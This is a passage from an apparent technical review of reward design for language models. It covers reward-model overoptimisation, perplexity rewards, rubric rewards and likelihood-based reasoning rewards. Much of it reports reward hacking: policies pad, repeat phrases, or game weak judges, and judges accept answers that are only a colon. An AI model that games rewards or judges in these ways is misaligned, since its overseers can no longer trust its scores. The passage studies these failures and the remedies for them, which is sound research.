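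The difference between two outputs' scores is the log-odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one, so a one-point difference means they prefer it by odds of 2.7 to 1. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ for their final models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. With that penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of an output that scores one point higher by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but it moves towards a policy that turns slight preferences, and slight errors in the reward model, into near certainties.

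### ROUGE against a reward model in summarisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained a reward model on 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, then used its score as the reward for PPO training. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The PPO-trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five points.

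The researchers compared the reward models with ROUGE using best-of-n selection, with up to 2,048 summaries per post from the same supervised model, and had people judge the results. With ROUGE, quality peaked after fewer samples and at a substantially lower level than with any of the three reward models, then fell faster. Since the pool of summaries was the same each time, the difference came from the metric and not the training algorithm.

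The next table shows how often each metric agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries from the same model was better.

| Source of the summaries | ROUGE | 6.7-billion reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion supervised model | 57.7% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7-billion supervised model | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7-billion model after reward training | 49.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

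When labellers compared summaries from the reward-trained model, ROUGE predicted their choices no better than chance. Labellers also agreed less with each other on these summaries, so part of the drop in ROUGE's accuracy may come from pairs that were harder to tell apart. The reward model still predicted labellers' choices about as well as another labeller did.

The larger reward model also detected errors that word overlap misses. When someone had swapped the roles of two people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time, whereas ROUGE-L gives half its maximum score to a sentence that swaps a killer and his victim. But the reward models also had loopholes. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller model usually scored a summary higher if it ended with "What should I do?" The larger model was biased towards longer summaries.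 When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version 66% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. When the improvement made the summary longer, the model and the humans both preferred the new version about 89% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues then weakened the KL penalty in steps, using an earlier reward model. Summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually a higher predicted preference went with a lower actual one. The final models had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from the starting model. At a divergence of 250, the summary of a post about taking up gymnastics read "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of different posts used the same misspelt "postponees", included the phrase "reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". Unlike the METEOR-trained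 stories, they still gave the rough gist of each post.

### The curves of overoptimisation

Measuring such a decline precisely takes a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores.

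Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score $R$ as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, the distance from the starting model. Setting their derivatives to zero gives the positions of the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Peak | $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
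| Whole gain lost | twice the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$, again unrelated to the KL coefficient, sets how quickly further optimisation stops helping. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

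The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. If quality peaked at 64 samples, the whole gain would, according to the formula, be lost only at almost 900,000 samples. A policy gradient has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal KL does not mean equal optimisation pressure across methods.

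Part of the shortfall is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the real share of any gain in the proxy score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the true reward and the noise in the proxy score have equal variances, half of the gain in the proxy score is real. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score as the part of the gain that isn't real. Such noise can shrink the real gain but can't reverse it, so the decline after the peak needs another cause, such as errors that get larger on unusual text.

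Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. Under PPO, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so the benefit of size appeared only in $\beta$. More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement that repeating the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from the reward but did not overoptimise sooner. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that it changed how far the policy moved but not the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

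### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the task as choosing the best of many responses whose true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the expected gain in true score is at most

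$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any others, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget adds no achievable gain and invites overoptimisation.

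They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square-root form. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter. The experiment used no human labels, and it selected and reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy.

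Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model, when a generator is trained directly on preference pairs, as in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization under PPO also fits this kind of training, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. A correction for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

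### When a more accurate judge trains a worse writer

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, which writes a verdict on the outputs, sometimes after reasoning at length. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason first with judges that answer at once, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The task was creative writing, and they used a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard.

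On a fixed set of story pairs, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly, at every size. The researchers then used each judge to train a writer. The writer produced two new stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO reinforced the pick. In seven of eight matched settings, the direct judge produced the better writer. With judge and writer both at 4 billion parameters, the writer's gold rating peaked at 961 under the direct judge. Under the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. An untrained reasoning judge was far less accurate on the fixed pairs, but the writer it trained was rated 542 at the same step.

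This adds to the evidence from METEOR and BLEU's references that agreement with a standard on existing text does little to predict how well a reward will work in training. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain. Like the direct judges, the gold judge gives its judgment immediately and was trained with the same supervised method, so it may have the same biases. It matched the Reddit votes on only 79% of pairs, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

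### What judges reward besides quality

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and names biases towards long answers, agreement with the user, and text that asserts its own correctness. Gehrmann cites studies that found preferences for confident-sounding answers and for style over content, but gives no effect sizes.

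Some judges accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, as correct in up to 35% of cases. At that rate, a model that can solve only 20% of the questions would get more reward by writing a colon than by trying to answer. The paper's own judges, trained to resist such answers, accepted almost none of them. However, the test covered only ten tricks, and a policy could find others during training.

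A rubric seems to leave less room for such tricks, because it splits quality into specific criteria for each prompt. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and all weights $w_k$ are positive, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with this reward. GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers met the criteria in some runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did so in others. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models rechecked the criteria that the answers had newly passed, and the researchers measured the share, by weight, that all three rejected.

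| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New passes the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New passes the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed only about 10% of all medical criteria. By the end, most of the new credit it gave the model was wrong, because training favors the criteria on which the checker errs. It typically erred by passing an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or by crediting a claim that the answer only implied. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong checker, the score reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint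 and was still rising.

A better checker doesn't help where the rubric itself is incomplete. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports results from Mahmoud and colleagues for training with a strong checker. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria for whether the answer mentions something. The trained model met 42.5% of these criteria, compared with 27.6% for the untrained model, by writing longer answers with more claims, but factual correctness and conciseness declined.

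When a rubric mostly checks for mentions, an extra claim can raise the score and doesn't lower it unless another criterion penalizes it. METEOR rewarded function words for much the same reason.

### Repairs to rubric rewards

Replacing the weak checker with the strong one cut the number of wrongly credited criteria to about a seventh, but the strong checker was much more expensive to run. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning signal. They generate answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model when the rubric is removed. This gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped shrinking at about the time real improvement stopped, whereas the training reward kept rising to the end or nearly so.

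*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step and scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. Hiding 30–50% of the rubric worked best when a stronger judge scored answers to questions from outside the training domain. The reason is less clear, but the method probably works by making training noisier rather than by removing the incentive to pad, because the score on random subsets, averaged over many steps, stays close to the score on the whole rubric. The method cannot add criteria missing from the rubric, a gap that *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses by looking for defects in the rubric and repairing them before training starts.

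### Metrics and reward models as one object

These faults would be familiar to anyone who has studied evaluation metrics, which supports Gehrmann's argument that two research communities are building the same thing. He tested the argument in both directions. The COMETKiwi test used translation pairs from a benchmark whose creators had called for more sophisticated methods. The 550-million-parameter metric beat GPT-4o on English-Chinese, and on English-German it scored 68%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for Aya Expanse, a 32-billion-parameter model. It was weaker on translations into English, scoring 59% on German-English against GPT-4o's 71%. In the other direction, he used a benchmark built for metrics and asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their articles. Their judgments correlated with human judgments at 0.50 at most, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained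 specifically for the task.

Neither test involved training a generator, so neither shows which scorer would make the better reward. Quality-estimation models closely related to COMETKiwi, when used as rewards, let translations drift into the wrong language.

Language-model judges may share errors. In the summary test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed only 73% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features. If so, a second language-model judge is a poor check on the first, and even the unanimous panel of Mahmoud and colleagues may have missed some errors. A metric with a different design and different training data makes a better check, which is one reason to follow Gehrmann's advice that the two fields share methods without merging.

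The separation has also left a gap in the evidence. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE and with simple measures such as length and copying, but not with a semantic metric like BERTScore. Their experiment shows that a network trained on human choices is a better reward than word overlap, but it remains unclear how much of the advantage comes from the human choices and how much from using a neural network at all. In the one direct comparison with METEOR, on CommonGen, the preference model led by only eight points.

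## Rewarding text for being predictable: perplexity as a fluency score

Every language model can score text without a reference or a human rating, because it assigns a probability to each token it reads. Grammatical sentences usually get higher probabilities than garbled ones, so researchers use these probabilities to measure fluency. Some have also tried them as a reward.

### Perplexity of a sentence and of its repetitions

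For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1. To use perplexity as a reward, developers reverse it, for example by taking its negative or by using the average log-probability instead.

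Suppose a language model gives the five words of "The ferry leaves at noon" probabilities of 0.1, 0.002, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05. The average log-probability is −3.085, so the perplexity is $e^{3.085}$, or 21.9. Now suppose the text repeats the sentence. A language model usually gives a phrase more probability once it has occurred, so assume 0.5 for each word of the second copy, 0.9 for each word of the third and 0.99 after that.

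| Text | Words | Perplexity | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence once | 5 | 21.9 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Twice | 10 | 6.6 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Three times | 15 | 3.6 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Ten times | 50 | 1.5 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

All four texts contain the same improbable first mention of "ferry", but in the longest one its effect on perplexity is averaged over 50 words, nearly all of them close to certain. A model rewarded for low perplexity therefore earns more by repeating itself, and the reward grows as the repetition continues.

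The last column moves the other way. Each additional word multiplies the probability of the whole text by a number below 1, so a reward based on whole-text probability favours short outputs. It would rank one copy above ten, and an empty text above one copy if the model assigned even a 1-in-100,000 probability to ending immediately.

Translation models do behave like this. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for ordinary beam search, which produced good translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones. When they divided each translation's model score by its length, the lengths returned to normal. That search also capped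 the length, for instance at 1.2 times that of the source, so it could not have found a long loop.

### Human text is not the most probable text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared human-written web text with text generated by GPT-2, using 5,000 continuations for each of several ways of choosing the next token. They also used GPT-2 to compute the perplexities. The last column gives the share of texts that ended by repeating a phrase at least three times.

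| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Most probable token at each step | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, here the smallest set with a combined probability of 95%. Its text came closest to human text in perplexity and did best in a test that combined human ratings with the model's probabilities.

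One prompt, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, produced both kinds of failure. With 32 candidates, beam search on GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, it ended the text immediately.

Holtzman and colleagues found that, for nearly all the phrases they tried, a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. People don't write this way, and the researchers suggest this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious. A predictable word carries little information, so an informative text must contain improbable words. They concluded that a generator should aim for a perplexity close to that of human text, and they doubted that larger models would remove the problem. The model they tested, GPT-2, is very small by current standards, but *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also reports surprisingly low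 perplexity for text stuck in loops.

### Strings of frequent phrases

A text can have low perplexity without looping. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built 256-token strings by joining random picks from the most frequent four-word sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles. One string includes "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". They scored the strings with GPT-2 and with RoBERTa, which predicts each token from the words on both sides.

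| Text | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written paragraphs | 25.6 | 2.99 |
| Strings from the 10 most frequent sequences | 4.5 | 1.14 |
| From the 50 most frequent | 11.6 | 2.47 |
| From the 100 most frequent | 18.2 | 3.97 |

GPT-2 scored every set of strings better than the human text, and RoBERTa did so for two of the three sets. The first word of each sequence is hard to predict because nothing leads up to it, but the words that complete a stock phrase are easy to predict, so the average hides the breaks between sequences. These strings resemble what the storytelling model wrote under METEOR, because frequent function words are a safe choice under both metrics.

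In a second test, He and colleagues left the human paragraphs intact and added copies of their last four words. GPT-2's perplexity fell from 21.8 to 15.5 with ten copies and to 8.1 with thirty. BARTScore, which also relies on a language model's probabilities, often improved too. One version's score on translations rose from −2.17 to −1.65. These higher scores for repetition help explain why a translation model trained on BARTScore learned to repeat "Mallorca!"

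A simple measure of variety detects such texts. In the strings made from ten sequences, 54% of the four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 2% in the human text. A fall in perplexity is therefore weak evidence of better text unless variety is checked too. In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, a 2026 paper on a sampling method, perplexity fell from 46.8 to 25.8 while the entropy of the words hardly changed (5.33 to 5.15), which suggests a real improvement. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), directly training a text model to stay on a topic lowered both perplexity and entropy, and the samples collapsed into a few repeated tokens.

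### A fluency reward for question generation

Hosking and Riedel (2019) tested perplexity as a reward in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* and had people rate the results. Their model took a passage with a marked answer and generated a question to match that answer. After ordinary training on human-written questions, they trained it further with REINFORCE on two rewards. The fluency reward was the negative perplexity of the question under a separate language model. The answerability reward measured how well a question-answering system recovered the marked answer.

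| Reward | Change in perplexity | Change in answerability score | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Answerability | +226 | +3.9 | −4.5 |
| Both | −16.3 | +2.0 | −2.6 |

Each reward improved its own score. For a passage that names John and Charles Wesley among the founders of Methodism, the model with the fluency reward kept repeating "according to the writings of the church's founders" and never reached a question. The model with the answerability reward wrote "who in anglicans ?", which points to the right place in the passage, where "anglicans" follows the two names.

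Training on both rewards improved both scores but lowered human ratings. Three workers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5, and the model's fluency rating fell from 3.34 before reward training to 3.05, while its relevance rating fell from 3.12 to 2.75. Human-written questions scored about 4.7 on both. Combining metrics had repaired BLEURT's hotel reviews in translation, but it didn't help here. The workers did not rate the model trained on fluency alone, so the evidence against that reward by itself is the looping example and the lower BLEU score.

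Hosking and Riedel trained with the ordinary next-word loss alongside the rewards. Keeping that loss had made a summariser trained on ROUGE-L more readable, but it was not enough here.

### When the model scores its own text

A text's perplexity depends partly on how closely the model that generated it resembles the model that scores it. He et al. trained GPT-2 models of three sizes to continue Wikipedia text, then scored the results with other copies of GPT-2. The smallest scorer gave the best (lowest) perplexity to text from the smallest generator: 21.1, compared with 24.4 for the largest. OPT, a larger model from another family, reversed the order, giving the same two generators 24.2 and 17.2.

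The resemblance is complete when the policy scores its own output during training. The expected log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y)] = -H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy. The maximum is zero, and the policy reaches it by always writing the same text. Any text will do, because the formula contains nothing about what the text is.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a small Qwen model rewarded for low entropy produced the same character whatever the prompt after a few updates. The paper proposes rewarding self-certainty instead, which is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from uniform, and reports that this improved mathematical reasoning without this collapse.

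Longer and broader tests gave less favourable results. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), self-certainty rose while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero for two small models. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that certainty rewards helped early in training, but by step 100 they had shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition had increased at least seventeenfold. With self-certainty as the only reward, the model in *Two is better than one* (2026) eventually wrote fixed templates of about 100 tokens.

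These outputs got shorter, although the scores are averages per token. The average can be high for any text whose tokens are all nearly certain, including memorised templates and loops.

### A likelihood bonus for following instructions

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had a better reason than most to reward likelihood. Their task combines a request, such as explaining relativistic speed, with constraints that a program can check, such as an emoji after every sentence. Training on the checks alone taught models to meet the constraints and neglect the request. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response $y$ given the request $x$ and the constraints $c$ is

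$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The program's verdict represents the first factor. Nothing in the reward represents the second, which is how probable the response would be as an answer to the request alone. The obvious remedy is to add it. With $\ell(y)$ as the average log-probability per token that the frozen starting model gives the response after reading only the request, they paid a bonus of

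$$0.1 \times e^{\ell(y)}$$

to responses that met at least one constraint. Since $e^{\ell}$ is 1 divided by the perplexity, this is a perplexity reward.

The table shows the effect on Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, rated response quality from 1 to 10.

| | Constraints met (%) | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
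| Program's checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The bonus raised log-likelihood well above its original level, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 4.5 to 2.0, but quality fell below that of the model trained on the checks alone. The average response more than tripled in length, to nearly the 2,048-token limit. The share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177, so the added length was mostly repetition.

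A bonus of at most 0.1 could do this, even though the checks are worth up to 1, because the researchers trained with GRPO. In its usual form, GRPO gives even tiny differences in score a strong effect. If all eight responses to a prompt meet the constraints, the bonus alone decides which of them training favours.

### Rewarding likelihood only within a band

Yoon and colleagues kept the likelihood score but stopped paying for more of it. Before training, the starting model writes two reference responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Both get a log-likelihood given the request alone, which sets a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. With $r$ as the share of constraints met, the reward in their method, CALIF, is

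$$R(y) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0, \\ r + 0.1 \ (\text{when } r > 0) & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1, \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell(y) > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

If the bounds come out in the wrong order, no response gets the bonus, and those above $\ell_1$ still get zero.

Take invented bounds of −1.8 and −1.1 and three responses that meet every constraint:

| Response | Log-likelihood | Reward with the plain bonus | Reward with the band |
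|---|---|---|---|
| A few words that ignore the request | −5.0 | 1.001 | 1.0 |
| A proper answer | −1.3 | 1.027 | 1.1 |
| One phrase repeated | −0.2 | 1.082 | 0 |

The plain bonus ranks the repeated phrase first, while the band ranks the proper answer first. Making that answer more predictable can't raise its reward under the band.

On Qwen3-1.7B, CALIF raised the share of prompts with all constraints met from 22.2% to 28.8%. Quality stayed at 4.01 and log-likelihood at −1.42, and the share of distinct two-token sequences was 0.698. Removing either bound brought back a fault:

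- Without the lower bound, nearly any unlikely response earns the bonus, so the bonus no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Quality fell to 2.16, the same as with the checks alone.
- Without the upper bound, quality fell to 3.51 and responses grew to 780 tokens. This was much less harmful than the plain bonus, probably because a fixed payment gives no reason to go on raising likelihood once a response has qualified.

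The upper bound is rough. If it comes from a single sampled answer to the request alone, another answer sampled the same way has an even chance of exceeding it and scoring zero. Answers that must also meet constraints are usually less likely, so the problem is smaller in practice. When Yoon and colleagues estimated the bounds from eight samples instead of one, the results barely changed.

Across five model settings with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6%, while quality went from 4.51 to 4.59. Training on the checks alone raised constraint satisfaction to 44.9%, but quality fell to 2.96. CALIF therefore achieved less than half the gain in constraint satisfaction that training on the checks alone did, though many of the responses behind that larger gain did not properly answer the request. In 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, CALIF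 beat the starting models in 40, and training on the checks alone did so in 14. Language models gave all the quality ratings and may all miss the same flaws, but the lengths and the counts of distinct sequences don't depend on a judge.

### Likelihood as a constraint and as a target

The KL penalty also contains a likelihood reward, but its entropy term prevents the collapse that likelihood would cause alone.

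A starting model might write one particular loop 0.1% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among 9,990 sensible answers, each with a probability of 0.01%. The loop is ten times as probable as any single sensible answer, so a policy that maximises likelihood writes only the loop. Under a KL penalty with no other reward, the best policy is the starting model, which still writes the loop 0.1% of the time. The starting model usually writes sensible text because there are so many sensible answers, although each one is improbable. A likelihood reward scores each text only by its own probability, so it doesn't account for the number of sensible answers.

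A stronger KL penalty did not solve Yoon and colleagues' problem. With the checks as the only reward, raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.05 restored quality to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.0%, barely above the starting model's 22.2%. The penalty compares the policy with the starting model's responses to the full prompt, including the constraints, which the starting model usually fails. CALIF scores likelihood given the request alone and treats all responses inside the band alike, so the policy can move away from the starting model's failures as long as its text remains about as predictable as a normal answer. CALIF still worked without the KL penalty.

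Hosking and Riedel's human ratings also support using likelihood as a limit. Across all rated questions, the fluency score had a correlation of only 0.355 with human fluency ratings. It identified the worst questions well but did not separate mediocre ones from good ones. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggested using it to filter or rerank questions already generated by a model. A filter with a fixed threshold removes gibberish and, like the band, gives no advantage to text that is more predictable than necessary. Reranking by the score alone is riskier because it would rank a repetitive loop first whenever the candidates included one.

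Likelihood can also work as a reward if it is applied only to texts the model didn't generate. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, trained only on human-written references and gave more weight to words to which an ordinarily trained model assigned high probability. They warned that the same reward would fail on the model's own outputs, where likelihood doesn't separate good text from bad. Their method improved question generation, with workers preferring the new model's question in 38% of pairs and the ordinary model's in 28.5%, and the rest tied.

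The new models gave the references a higher perplexity than the ordinary models did, with a rise from 29 to 158 in one experiment. This perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, whereas a fluency reward measures how predictable the model's own text is. Pang and He attribute the rise to the model becoming nearly certain of the easy words in the references and giving very little probability to the hard ones. This made its perplexity worse but improved the questions it wrote.

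## Rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer likely

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them by sampling an answer after the reasoning and rewarding the model if the answer is correct. This works for a mathematics problem that ends in a number, but not for a proof, an explanation or a chapter of a novel. A reference-likelihood reward doesn't require checking the model's answer. After the model writes its reasoning, the training software appends a reference answer instead of sampling one. A language model, often the one in training, then computes the probability of each reference token, and reasoning that makes the reference more probable gets a higher reward.

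When Yoon and colleagues rewarded a model for the likelihood of its own text, it learned to write long, repetitive responses. With a reference answer, the scored text is fixed, so repetition in the reasoning raises the reward only if it makes that answer easier to predict.

### Turning token probabilities into one number

For a question $x$, a piece of reasoning (or trace) $z$ and a reference answer of $T$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the probability of the reference's token $t$, given the question, the trace and the earlier reference tokens. The main designs combine these probabilities in different ways:

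| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$ |
| Mean probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t$ |
| Mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$ |

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed the probability reward, under the name VeriFree, in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. It is the probability that an answer sampled after the trace would match the reference word for word. This equals the average right-or-wrong reward over all the answers the model might sample, and computing it directly avoids the noise of sampling one.

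*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean probability $r$ and subtracts $r'$, the score the same reference gets with no reasoning. It then clips the difference to the range from 0 to 1.

The log-probability reward is the quantity that ordinary next-token training increases. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called JEPO, which averages the probabilities over a group of traces before taking the logarithm.

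### One answer under three rewards

Suppose the question is which lake is the main source of the White Nile, and the reference answer is "Lake Victoria", with one token per word. One reasoning trace leads to the wrong lake, Lake Tanganyika. Another leads to the right lake, but the likely answer after it is "Victoria" alone, so "Lake" is an unlikely next word. The probabilities in this example are invented.

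| Trace | "Lake" | "Victoria" | Product | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lake | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −1.97 |
| Right lake, different wording | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.45 | −1.26 |

Mean probability ranks the wrong trace first because it gives nearly full credit for "Lake". The product and the mean log-probability rank the right trace first. These two always rank traces for the same reference in the same order, since a logarithm rises with its input.

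Probability and log-probability rewards can still favour different policies, because training averages the reward over many traces. Suppose one policy's reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.001 otherwise, while another's gives it 0.3 every time. The first policy has the higher average probability (0.45 against 0.30), but the second has the higher average log-probability (−1.2 against −3.5), because the logarithm heavily penalises reasoning that almost rules out the right answer.

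Yu and colleagues chose the mean because the product is too sensitive to a single unexpected word. If a synonym changes the token probabilities from (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.01, 0.7, 0.9), the product falls by 80%, while the mean falls only from 0.55 to 0.54. The disadvantage of the mean, as the lake example shows, is that easily predicted words can outweigh the word that matters.

### Short answers: similar accuracy, different confidence

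Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards with each other and with a conventional reward for answers that match the reference exactly. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5. The short-answer tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The models wrote 32 traces per problem, and the baseline for each trace was the average reward of the other 31.

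The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model answers greedily and when it samples each token according to its probability. The perplexity is that of the reference answer, given the model's reasoning.

| Reward | Qwen on MATH: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity | Llama on DeepScaleR: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 137.3 |
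| Supervised, no reasoning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Exact match | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 | 31.8 | 28.5 | 10.3 |
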